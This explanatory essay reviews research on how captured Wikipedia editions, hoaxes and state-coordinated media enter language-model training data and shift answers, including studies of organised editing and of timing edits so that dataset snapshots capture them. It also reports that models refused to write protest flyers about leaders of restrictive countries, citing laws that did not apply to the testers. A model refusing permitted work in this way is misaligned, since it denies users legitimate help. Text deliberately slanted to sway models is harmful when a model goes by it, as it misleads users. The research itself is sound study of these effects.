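Creanga and colleagues can explain this without a conspiracy, since Romanian editors naturally read Romanian historians. But it makes capture harder to detect in a model's answers, because a chatbot that gives a patriotic account of Posada in Romanian may simply have learned what most Romanian books say.

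Klein fears that ChatGPT will pass Wikipedia's errors to more and more people, according to *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia’s historical accounts*, an article in The Panther, the student newspaper of Chapman University, where she teaches. She didn't test this. On the Holocaust in Poland, an English-language model is also trained on a good deal of scholarship and journalism that would compete with Wikipedia's account. The danger is probably greater for obscure villages and individuals that few other texts mention.

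### Pages that nobody checked

Zhemao, a pseudonymous editor of Chinese Wikipedia, spent the decade to 2022 inventing medieval Russian history. She read Russian sources through machine translation and made up material to fill the gaps. She eventually wrote more than 200 connected articles on wars, nobles and a great silver mine at Kashin. Sixth Tone reported that she had posed as a scholar with a Russian degree. Her articles had footnotes, so they nominally met the rule that readers must be able to check a claim, but hardly any Chinese editors could read the works she cited. A novelist looking for material noticed the problem in June 2022. Zhemao apologised, and volunteers deleted most of what she had written.

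The problem with the Scots edition was its language. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote more than 23,000 articles, about a third of the edition, largely in English with Scottish-looking spelling. This went on for about seven years, until a Scots speaker complained on Reddit in 2020 and volunteers began correcting and deleting pages. Rules on neutrality and sources would not have prevented it. A model trained on those articles might learn correct facts but also a form of Scots that nobody speaks.

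Greenlandic Wikipedia never had enough Greenlandic-speaking editors to check what other people added, and much of that text came from translation software. One article gave Canada a population of 41. The edition's administrator eventually asked Wikimedia to close it, and Wikimedia agreed in 2025. Because there is so little Greenlandic text online, bad translations are likely to end up in the training data of later translation programs.

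The problem also affects larger languages, though less severely. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia positions itself as a defence against AI slop* (2026) reports that only a few hundred active editors maintain the Telugu, Marathi and Tamil editions, which each serve tens of millions of speakers. Since 2024, volunteers have flagged more than 4,800 articles across Wikipedia as possibly containing AI-written text. A Princeton study found AI-written text in about 5 percent of the English pages created in a single month.

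Quality filters may not reliably remove hoaxes from training data. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) found that open models predicted known Wikipedia hoaxes less well than genuine articles, which suggests that a filter might pick hoaxes out. But a simpler explanation is that the models had very likely trained on the genuine articles, while volunteers had deleted many of the hoaxes before developers could copy them. When the researchers trained models to spot hoaxes directly, the models performed poorly at a realistic mix of one hoax to a hundred genuine articles. They scored around 50 percent on F1, a measure that falls both when a detector misses hoaxes and when it flags genuine articles.

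### Corrections that don't reach the copies

Correcting a Wikipedia article does not change older copies of it or models that have already finished training. Developers may also train new models on an old copy, because a fixed dataset lets researchers compare results. In 2026, for example, Brazilek and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of well-rated English articles assembled in 2016. Training on it today would still include an error that volunteers corrected on Wikipedia in 2017. Researchers have also studied whether someone could time an edit so that a dataset snapshot captures it before volunteers undo it.

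Deleting an article does not remove the versions others have made from it. By the time a correction comes, people may have translated the article into other languages or paraphrased it on other sites, and developers may have used a model to turn it into questions and answers.

Training on a fresh copy helps, but less than one might expect, because the copies developers normally use contain only the current text of each article, without its earlier versions or talk page. A model can learn from the repaired Jasenovac article that Jasenovac was an extermination camp, but the copy doesn't state that the older description was wrong. If that description survives elsewhere in the training data, both can influence the model's answers.

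Scientific retractions are a useful comparison because journals announce them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that the models tested identified only 12 to 18 percent of a set of high-profile retracted articles. They wrongly described 0.1 percent of sound articles as retracted, so they had learned a little from the notices. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small version of Olmo 3 confidently repeating an invalidated scientific finding. Most Wikipedia corrections are not announced outside the site, so models would presumably register them even less often. Zhemao's hoaxes are an exception, since journalists around the world wrote about them.

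### The animal-welfare edits

The study of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians by Brazilek and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect of an organised group of editors on models. The group hasn't captured the encyclopedia, since its 125 edits, on 115 pages, are sourced additions that survived ordinary review. If these edits influence models, organised editing can do so within the rules. One of the paper's three authors belongs to the group, and the other two also disclose ties to animal-welfare research.

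The researchers used three methods. The first, TrackStar, compares gradients, where a text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. If a passage and a question have similar gradients, training on the passage should help the model answer the question. The researchers took 36 passages on animal welfare from the edited pages and paired each with a passage on another subject from the same page, such as the company's history or shop locations. They then used a Llama model with eight billion parameters to rank all 72 passages against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and politicians.

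For the animal-welfare questions, the group's passages took 68 percent of the top five places, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Their share fell slightly, to 66.6 percent of the top ten and 63.7 percent of the top 15. For the other questions, their share was close to half at every cut-off, including 51.7 percent of the top five.

MAGIC, the second method, estimates what would happen if a passage had been missing from training. The influence of a passage *d* on a question *q* is

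influence(*d*, *q*) = penalty on *q* with *d* − penalty on *q* without *d*,

so a strongly negative number means that the passage helped a lot. Here the researchers gave a model with one billion parameters a short extra round of training on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random pieces of WikiText-103. They repeated this with the passages in five different orders. Every time, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions all came from the group. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did.

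The third, simpler method was to train one copy of the small model on the group's passages and another on the random ones, then measure each copy's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the group's passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
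| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The copy trained on animal-welfare passages was 32 percent better at predicting such text than the other copy and 29 percent better than the original model.

All three results agree, but each is close to what one would expect of any text on any subject. A question about hens should have more in common with a passage about cages than with one about shop locations. The researchers acknowledge that they had no animal-welfare passages by other writers for comparison, so they can't tell whether the group's wording mattered. TrackStar also doesn't require the model to have trained on the passages. The researchers supplied all 72 themselves, so the 68 percent doesn't show that any edit had influenced Llama before the study.

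The researchers say in the abstract that they measured perplexity on "held-out" text, meaning text the model had not trained on, but they describe no such split in the methods. The model may therefore have been tested on passages it had trained on. Training on the random passages, which nobody wrote to influence anything, improved perplexity on similar text by about as much.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect has already reached the leading chatbots. They reason that training on far more text would dilute the edits only two to five times compared with their experiment, because developers upweight Wikipedia and train on it repeatedly. That estimate seems much too low. In the experiment, the group's passages made up half of the extra training. If all 118 passages average 300 tokens each, they total about 35,000 tokens. Even multiplied by nine, as the paper does to account for upweighting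 and repetition, they would make up only one token in 47 million in a training run of 15 trillion. Olmo 3 also shows that not all developers upweight Wikipedia in pretraining, and a model may learn nothing from a claim that rare.

The paper's better argument is that news sites and campaign groups publish the same facts, so those facts appear many times in a large model's training data. This repetition makes it more likely that a chatbot can describe a supermarket's broken promise on eggs, but less likely that the Wikipedia edit is the reason.

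The researchers conclude in their abstract that such a campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics", but they measured only prediction, which doesn't always match what a chatbot tells people. In their rankings, passages with concrete, dated commitments had the most influence, and scorecards and brief statements of a politician's position had little. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), which tested how models reason about animal welfare after training, found that moralised and evaluative wording shifted them more than concrete description of the same scenarios. If that holds generally, Wikipedia's rule against passing judgment in its own voice may limit how far advocates who follow it can change a model's values, while still letting them add to the facts the model learns.

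The study is evidence that small models learn from text like this when they train on a lot of it, and that the effect is limited to the subject of that text. It doesn't show that 125 edits have changed any leading model.

### What a real test would look like

No published study appears to have tested whether models trained on a captured edition repeat its errors. The closest is the benchmark in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, for which Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one of the kind that governments or movements have promoted. They then asked five mid-sized models about every event in 11 formats, from a plain question to a museum label, and had three other models judge which account each answer was closer to.

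With neutral prompts, the share of answers that failed to match the factual account ranged from 10.6 percent (Grok-3-mini) to 31.6 percent (Mistral-7B). When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, the share rose to between 81 and 97 percent. The neutral figures include plain errors as well as revisionism. For example, a model asked about the 1957 nuclear accident at Kyshtym described a burst dam that never existed, which reflects a lack of knowledge rather than Soviet propaganda. Ortu and colleagues didn't trace any answer to its source, so they could not tell whether it came from Wikipedia, school textbooks, newspapers or the model's own invention.

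To test the Croatian case, researchers could start from the edition's public history. They would list claims that it made between 2017 and 2020, that editors later corrected, and that are hard to find anywhere else. The last condition is the difficult one, because the Croatian far right also publishes newspapers and books. They would then train two models on identical data, except that one set includes the captured articles and the other the repaired ones. With search switched off, they would ask both models about each claim in several wordings, in Croatian, Serbian and English, and calculate *S*, the share of wordings to which a model gives the claim as plain fact. The effect of the capture would be

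effect = average *S* (captured text) − average *S* (repaired text).

Since the order of training texts affects what a model retains, researchers would need to repeat the training several times. They should also keep the articles at roughly the share of the data they would have in practice, or the result would have the same weakness as the animal-welfare study. Training a large model twice from scratch would be expensive, but researchers could rerun only the last stages of an open one, provided they reported that text seen late in training tends to affect a model more.

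Zhemao's hoaxes allow a cheaper test on models that already exist. She invented people and events that no earlier book or website mentioned, and her articles about them stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for years while developers such as Baidu were training on it. A tester could ask a model, in Chinese, about the inventions that journalists never wrote about. Models often make up answers about things that don't exist, so the tester should also ask about invented names that nobody has published. If the model gives Zhemao's dates and figures, but only vague or varying answers about the unpublished names, it learned her story from her articles or copies of them. The test needs no access to training data, so outsiders could run it on the closed models that most people use.

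## Whether state control of text changes models' answers

In 2021, Yang and Roberts studied the effect of state supervision by comparing word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike with embeddings trained in the same way on Chinese Wikipedia. They measured how differently the two sets treated political words. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison by training matched models on a captured Wikipedia edition and its repaired version.

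A word embedding is a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that represents how a body of text uses a word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "purse" ends up close to "handbag" and far from "airplane". If you picture each list as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is near 1 for words used in much the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The association score of a word *t* is

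s(*t*) = average cos(*t*, positive words) − average cos(*t*, negative words).

Yang and Roberts calculated this score for groups of words on one theme, such as democracy, and compared the two encyclopedias:

effect size = (average s in Baike − average s in Wikipedia) ÷ standard deviation of s

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The study used two sets of positive and negative words. The first came from Communist Party propaganda, which associates China's system with stability and prosperity and Western democracy with chaos and decline. The second came from a general Chinese dictionary of praise and criticism. As a benchmark, the study also compared Wikipedia with seven decades of the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*.

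| Theme | Baike, propaganda words | Baike, general words | *People's Daily*, propaganda words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.51 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

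A negative number means a less favourable association than in Wikipedia. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but on most themes Baike differed from Wikipedia in the same direction as the Party's newspaper did. One would expect this if Baike's editors may cite only government outlets on political subjects.

The last row covers 18 dissidents and other people the Party denounces. Yang and Roberts expected Baike's associations with them to be more negative than Wikipedia's. They were much more negative when measured with the propaganda words, but less negative when measured with the general ones. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baike has too little text about these people to produce a stable association. Two-thirds of the 18 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baike, although Baike was 16 times larger. Censorship by omission may therefore make software's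 associations with a dissident unstable rather than negative.

### Headlines about freedom

To see whether these associations affect a practical task, Yang and Roberts trained programs to classify Chinese news headlines as positive or negative. The programs learned from the same labelled headlines and differed only in their embeddings. The researchers then tested them on headlines from Google News that contained the political words.

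Programs with Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than programs with Wikipedia's did, and gave more positive ratings to headlines about people the Party praises. There was no consistent difference on headlines about the Party itself. When a headline said Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, one Baike program labelled it negative, while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human readers labelled it positive. Wikipedia's version sometimes erred where Baike's did not. For instance, only Baike's version agreed with the human readers that a headline blaming freedom for cancel culture was negative.

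Overall accuracy was nearly the same. The best type of program got 82.8 percent right with Baike and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen Baike and had no reason to notice the political difference.

The experiment shows that the choice of encyclopedia mattered, but not how much of the effect came from censorship, because the two encyclopedias also differ in size, subject matter and where their editors live. Yang and Roberts point out that censorship influences who becomes an editor and what those people know, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baike would contain. They consider Chinese Wikipedia the nearest available substitute. The experiment also couldn't test what a chatbot would state as settled fact, because embeddings can't answer questions.

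### State news in the training text

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team that studied the press. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), describes six linked studies of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. The team had two collections of such text from China. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central authorities. Many of these ran in commercial newspapers, whose readers would not have known who wrote them. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

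The first study searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. The researchers counted a document as matched if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. To choose the cut-off, they had two people read sample pairs of documents and articles. For pairs just above the cut-off, one reader judged that 86 percent involved one text copying the other or both copying a common source, and the other reader put the figure at 95 percent.

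More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Most matched documents shared only some passages with the state's version and were not reprints.

About 12 percent of the matched documents came from websites that the researchers could identify as Chinese government sites or mainland news outlets. The rest came from other sites, where official phrasing had spread through copying and habit. A developer who blocked every site on the researchers' lists would therefore have left most of the matched documents in the training data.

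Developers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, many of them strings of slogans about Xi Jinping Thought and the "Four Consciousnesses". They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked how closely its continuation matched the last ten. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they reproduced common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. These results make it very likely that the models had trained on state-coordinated media, but the percentages don't measure how much of it they had stored, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be especially likely to memorise.

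### State news against encyclopedias

One comparison in the paper suggests that encyclopedias may not be the main way for a government to influence models. CulturaX contained about 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, and 16 times as many as pages from all of Baidu's sites, which include its news and question-and-answer services as well as Baike. On these figures, China's government could have a large effect on a model trained on almost no encyclopedia text.

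The ratio of 41 exaggerates the imbalance, though, because it includes state text wherever someone copied it but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied passages from both, the ratio fell to 12.

The state's advantage over Wikipedia in number of documents would fall further in a finished training mix, because developers often add a complete copy of Wikipedia to their web crawls. CulturaX contains only about 76,000 pages from Chinese Wikipedia's site, while the full edition that the researchers downloaded had nearly 1.4 million. Adding that edition once would reduce the advantage to little more than two to one. If a developer trained on it three times, as YuLan's developers did with encyclopedias, the mix would have more Wikipedia documents than documents matched to state text. This calculation is rough because documents vary in length, but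 it shows how much the imbalance depends on the developer.

However, the state's text is concentrated on the subjects the state cares about. Most Wikipedia articles aren't about politics, so adding them to the training data doesn't balance an official account of a Party congress. In Chinese training data, the press probably outweighs any encyclopedia on national leaders and institutions, but not on the obscure places and people that the press ignores.

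The two sources also overlap. Baike's editors must rely on government outlets for political entries, so some of those entries may be among the matched documents. Replacing Baike with another encyclopedia would remove those copies but leave the newspaper articles they came from.

### Training a model on scripted news

Finding state text in the training data doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had trained on very little Chinese. They trained each copy of the model further on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first was scripted news from the state-controlled press, and the second was unscripted news from the same press, matched to the first by topic, year and length. The third was ordinary web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media. They then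 gave every copy the same English training in how to answer questions.

The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama 2 model without the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues needed about as many documents to implant a single false claim, while here they shifted answers on a range of political questions.

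The researchers give one example at length, the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents:

| Further training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocratic country |
| Ordinary web text | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | China is not an autocratic country; its political system is a hybrid |
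| Scripted news | China is not an autocratic country; it is a democratic one |

None of the models attributed its answer to anyone or mentioned that people disagree. The scripted articles changed an unqualified answer to its opposite. This comes close to changing what a model treats as settled fact, although a proper test would need several wordings of the question.

All three sets of documents made answers at least somewhat more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar events, and this difference is better evidence that coordination itself matters. Repetition may explain the difference, since scripts make many newspapers use the same words for the same idea.

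The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese, but English answers changed too. It carried over best to traditional Chinese characters and Japanese, and less well to Korean, in line with how many tokens each writing system shares with simplified Chinese.

The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary training. The state's articles were added near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence, and Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset them. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1. They present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not the size of the effect in a commercial model.

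### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from China's official press, their answers should be more favorable to its government in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, then asked nine research assistants which answer reflected better on its subject. The assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for questions about other countries, where the result was close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

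Other models judged which answers about China were more favourable to it. They chose the Chinese-language answer in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. Several models' Chinese-language answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions from real users, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. It found the same gap. In the ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests in Chinese were for text to use in school essays or at work, and 30 percent were for information or an opinion. Some of what ChatGPT writes about Chinese politics will therefore reach readers as a student's or an official's own words.

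A gap between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without state scripts, though state control of the press may be part of the reason. Developers may also have done more post-training in English. The percentage of comparisons won also doesn't measure how far apart the answers were, since a single warm adjective can decide a comparison.

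Falsehoods are a harder test than favourability. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, an audit for the media-rating company NewsGuard, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. When prompted as an ordinary user might prompt them, the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. The gap was about 20 answers out of 220 in each language, and three chatbots, including ChatGPT, repeated the claims more often in English. Many of the chatbots also searched the web and cited what they found, so the audit can't show whether a repeated claim came from training data or search results.

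### Newer models

By the time *Nature* published the paper, companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers repeated several studies on newer ones. The *Model Audit* page of their companion website compares Chinese and English answers from nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers, which reduces the risk that the result reflects one model's bias.

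DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had the smallest gap, with its Chinese answer winning only 59 percent of comparisons. Its English answers were already so favourable that they left little room for a difference. In English, for example, it called China's political system "whole-process people's democracy", the official term. Comparing languages can therefore reveal the influence of training text in a model that is otherwise fairly critical, but it would miss a model that gives the government's view in both languages.

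The researchers changed one rule in the repeat: they left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5 percent, so their results cover only the questions they answered.

Newer and larger models also completed more of the state's phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Some of that increase may come from the prompt, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. Still, the results give no sign that developers have removed this material from their training data.

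### Laws can have an effect without any state text

A pro-government answer isn't enough to identify its cause. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's earlier model R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did for 99 percent of questions, in both languages. DeepSeek's developers had to satisfy Chinese regulators, so post-training could account for much of that difference.

Foreign laws also seem to affect American models. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Board asked ten models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers, about leaders of ten countries. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries.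 Gemini 3 Pro refused to write any flyer against Cambodia's king, and when it refused requests about Cambodia or Thailand, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The testers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply.

State propaganda is not needed to explain these refusals, because a model can learn that such a law exists from an accurate article about it. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, which suggests that developers can prevent the behaviour. Refusing to write a flyer is also different from giving a false account of a government. A refusal limits what users can get a chatbot to do, but it doesn't show what the chatbot treats as fact.

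### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study in the *Nature* paper tests whether the pattern holds outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway, where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live. In those languages, one country's press is likely to supply much of the training text about its politics. Text in a language like Spanish would mix the output of many governments.

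Researchers asked four models about different countries' leaders and institutions, in each country's own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used Spanish as the comparison language, so the way English-language writers describe authoritarian states can't fully explain it. The pattern did not appear when the models answered questions about the United States or China in the same national languages, so it is unlikely that some languages produce more favourable answers whatever the subject.

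The result held for newer models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, shows a clear relationship for GPT-5.5. But comparing models is complicated by their different refusal rates, which *Cross-National Audit*, another page of the companion site, lists as 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This is a correlation across countries, and press freedom also correlates with wealth, education and many other factors. The researchers say the case for a causal link depends on combining this result with the Chinese studies. The missing evidence is a comparison of the same large commercial model trained with and without the state's text, which only a developer could supply.

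### State media in 114 languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large open training datasets, one in English and one in other languages, for any page from a state media outlet, rather than starting from known scripts as the Chinese studies did. Their own dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or about 58 million once repeated crawls of the same page are removed. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet for government control. "State media" here includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as well as outlets such as Russia's RT.

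In the English data, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Most of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level as publishers blocked the crawlers that collect training text, while controlled outlets mostly stayed available. Unlike publishers that want payment for their journalism, governments that want their message repeated have no good reason to block crawlers.

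The 93 percent figure is a share of pages from state media of every kind, which made up only 0.36 percent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore rose only slightly, from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent. The count excludes private newspapers. Li and colleagues also applied the 2025 ratings to every year. With the 2022 ratings, controlled outlets' share of state media pages would have risen from 33 to 82 percent.

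The label "controlled" is also broad, so an article from an outlet that carries it may be propaganda or sound reporting. The label covers Al Jazeera, which English Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable. Since 2025 it has also covered the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, which State Media Monitor previously rated independent.

The shares are much higher in some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8 percent of web pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. Uyghur had only 166,000 pages, so about 30,000 state media articles gave it the highest share of any language. These pages may not all favour Beijing. About 40 percent had no rating for government control, and Radio Free Asia, which is labelled "controlled", has long reported in Uyghur on China's repression. In Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, state media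 supplied about 7 percent of pages, all from independent broadcasters.

In Chinese, by contrast, state media outlets supplied only 0.2 percent of pages, because the language has so much other text. This is compatible with the 1.64 percent in the *Nature* paper, because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues traced the text wherever people had copied it. Counts by website may badly understate the state's influence in other languages too.

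Li and colleagues also compared what Russian and Ukrainian state media report. In English, their sample had about 216,000 articles from Russian outlets and only 4,000 from Ukrainian ones, though in the countries' own languages the two sides published similar amounts about Crimea. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it. Neither outlet attributed its claim to anyone.

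### Looking up state media

Governments could also influence an answer through pages that a model reads after the user asks a question. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, each asked in the languages of the countries claiming the territory. Four models had to choose one claimant when given no documents, Wikipedia articles or articles from state media.

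When models read one country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. English articles aimed at foreign readers had the largest effect, even when the question was in another language. Answers differed less between languages when the models read articles from all the claimants together, so a search that returns several governments' accounts helps somewhat.

Li and colleagues also report that state media made answers less factual in eight of 16 comparisons and more factual in two, whereas Wikipedia articles made them more factual in seven of eight. But they define a factual answer as one that agrees with Wikipedia. A model given Wikipedia articles should therefore score well, and one given Russia's and Ukraine's claims side by side may score worse because those claims show that ownership is disputed. The models also had to name a single owner, so they could not answer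 that ownership is disputed, as an encyclopedia usually would. The four models tested, which included GPT-4o and a small Llama, are now old, and current ones may handle such articles differently.

### Filtering as a response

Developers can try to remove state media from a model's training data. The Latvian company Tilde tried this for a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages, as described in *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026). Tilde first blocked websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, using lists of the kind that Latvia's media regulator maintains. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde used a program to sort that text into 200 topics by which words tend to occur together, then deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This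 removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

The second step addresses a weakness of the first, since official phrasing spreads far beyond official sites. But it removes text by subject, whether or not the text is false. A Russian exile's criticism of the invasion has much the same keywords as an army press release, so the filter could discard both. Deleting Russian text about LGBT people also removes what gay Russians have written about their own lives, which the Russian state already tries to keep out of public view by law. On that subject, a filter meant to counter the state could leave the same gap that the state wants.

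Deciding which sites and topics were harmful was an editorial judgement, much like those encyclopedia editors make. English Wikipedia's editors have also rejected RT as a source, but they did so in public and still write articles about the war from other sources. Using a media regulator's blocklist also gives a government influence over the training data, even if that government is democratic.

Leaving all the state text in the training data would also be a choice. The amount of state text on the web depends on how much governments spend on it and on which other publishers block crawlers, and neither is a measure of how much weight the text deserves. Yang and Roberts asked what an unbiased treatment of democracy or surveillance would look like, and the only standard they could suggest was a corpus from which nobody had excluded ideas in advance. Baidu Baike doesn't meet that standard, and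 neither does a Russian corpus with its history and politics removed.

The French company Mistral also uses filtering. It told Lin and Blachez that it removes disinformation sources from its training data and blacklists untrustworthy sites when its chatbot searches. In their audit, the chatbot's answer in Mandarin still cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, for the claim that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Its answer in English was that there was no credible evidence of such a petition.

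It is unclear whether Tilde's filter worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge but not its answers about the war. The model may have learned about the war from Ukrainian, Latvian or English text, but models often fail to carry facts over from one language to another. With the filter, a user who asks about the war in Russian might get a better answer or just a vague one.

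## Whether models inherit standards of neutrality and sourcing

Adding or removing training text changes which claims a model learns. One-sided text would do less harm if the model had also learned how Wikipedia's editors are supposed to handle such text. Training on Wikipedia would then spread the editors' rules as well as their articles, which would greatly strengthen the case for open editing.

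### Telling a rule from a statement

A model can repeat an encyclopedia's statements about a subject without inheriting the rules its editors would apply to new subjects. Asking about a subject the encyclopedia covers can't show whether the model has inherited those rules. If Wikipedia's article reads "Survivors say that soldiers fired first; the army disputes this," a model may copy the attribution with the rest of the sentence without having learned when to attribute other claims.

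A fair test needs a dispute that no encyclopedia has covered, such as one that began after training ended or one that the tester invented. The tester gives the model several documents about it and varies how they relate to each other. Two independent historians might agree about who fired first, or disagree. An anonymous post might contradict them both, once or five times over. An editor following Wikipedia's policies would attribute the claim if the historians disagreed and otherwise state it plainly, however often the post appeared. A simple score would be

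R = share of answers that attribute the claim when good sources conflict − share that attribute it when they agree.

A model that attributes everything or nothing scores 0. A model gets close to 1 only if what it attributes depends on the state of the sources.

A high score would still not show that the encyclopedia was responsible, because a model could also learn to attribute claims from journalism or in post-training. To isolate the encyclopedia's effect, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes it, then compare their scores. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from experiments that each test part of the question.

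### What a training copy leaves out

A model has little chance to learn Wikipedia's rules about sources from the copies that developers use. Many use a dataset called wikimedia/wikipedia. According to documentation from Oumi (2025), which makes open-source tools for training models, each item holds one article's text, title, web address and identifying number, and the cleaning removes the formatting and "unwanted sections (references, etc.)". The fields don't include talk pages or earlier versions of the article.

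This cleaning removes more evidence of Wikipedia's verifiability policy than of its neutrality policy. Neutral wording such as "Survivors say" is part of the sentence, but the evidence of verifiability is mostly in the footnotes. Without them, a sentence that six historians support looks the same as one that nobody has sourced. A model can learn from the remaining text that editors tend to attribute claims about massacres and rarely attribute claims about boiling points. It can't easily learn that this depends on whether the sources agree, because the sources don't appear next to the article. It may train on some of the same histories and newspapers elsewhere, but nothing connects them to the sentences they support.

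The usual copy also leaves out the disputes, so a model trained on it sees the first sentence of the "Gaza genocide" article without the argument behind it.

Some newer datasets keep more structure. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, lists machine-readable versions of the English and French Wikipedias that it introduced with the Wikimedia Foundation. It says the "edit history and citation trail" behind every article makes the content traceable, but doesn't say whether the datasets include either. Developers can use the footnotes on Wikipedia's website to check a claim, but a model doesn't benefit from footnotes that are missing from its training text.

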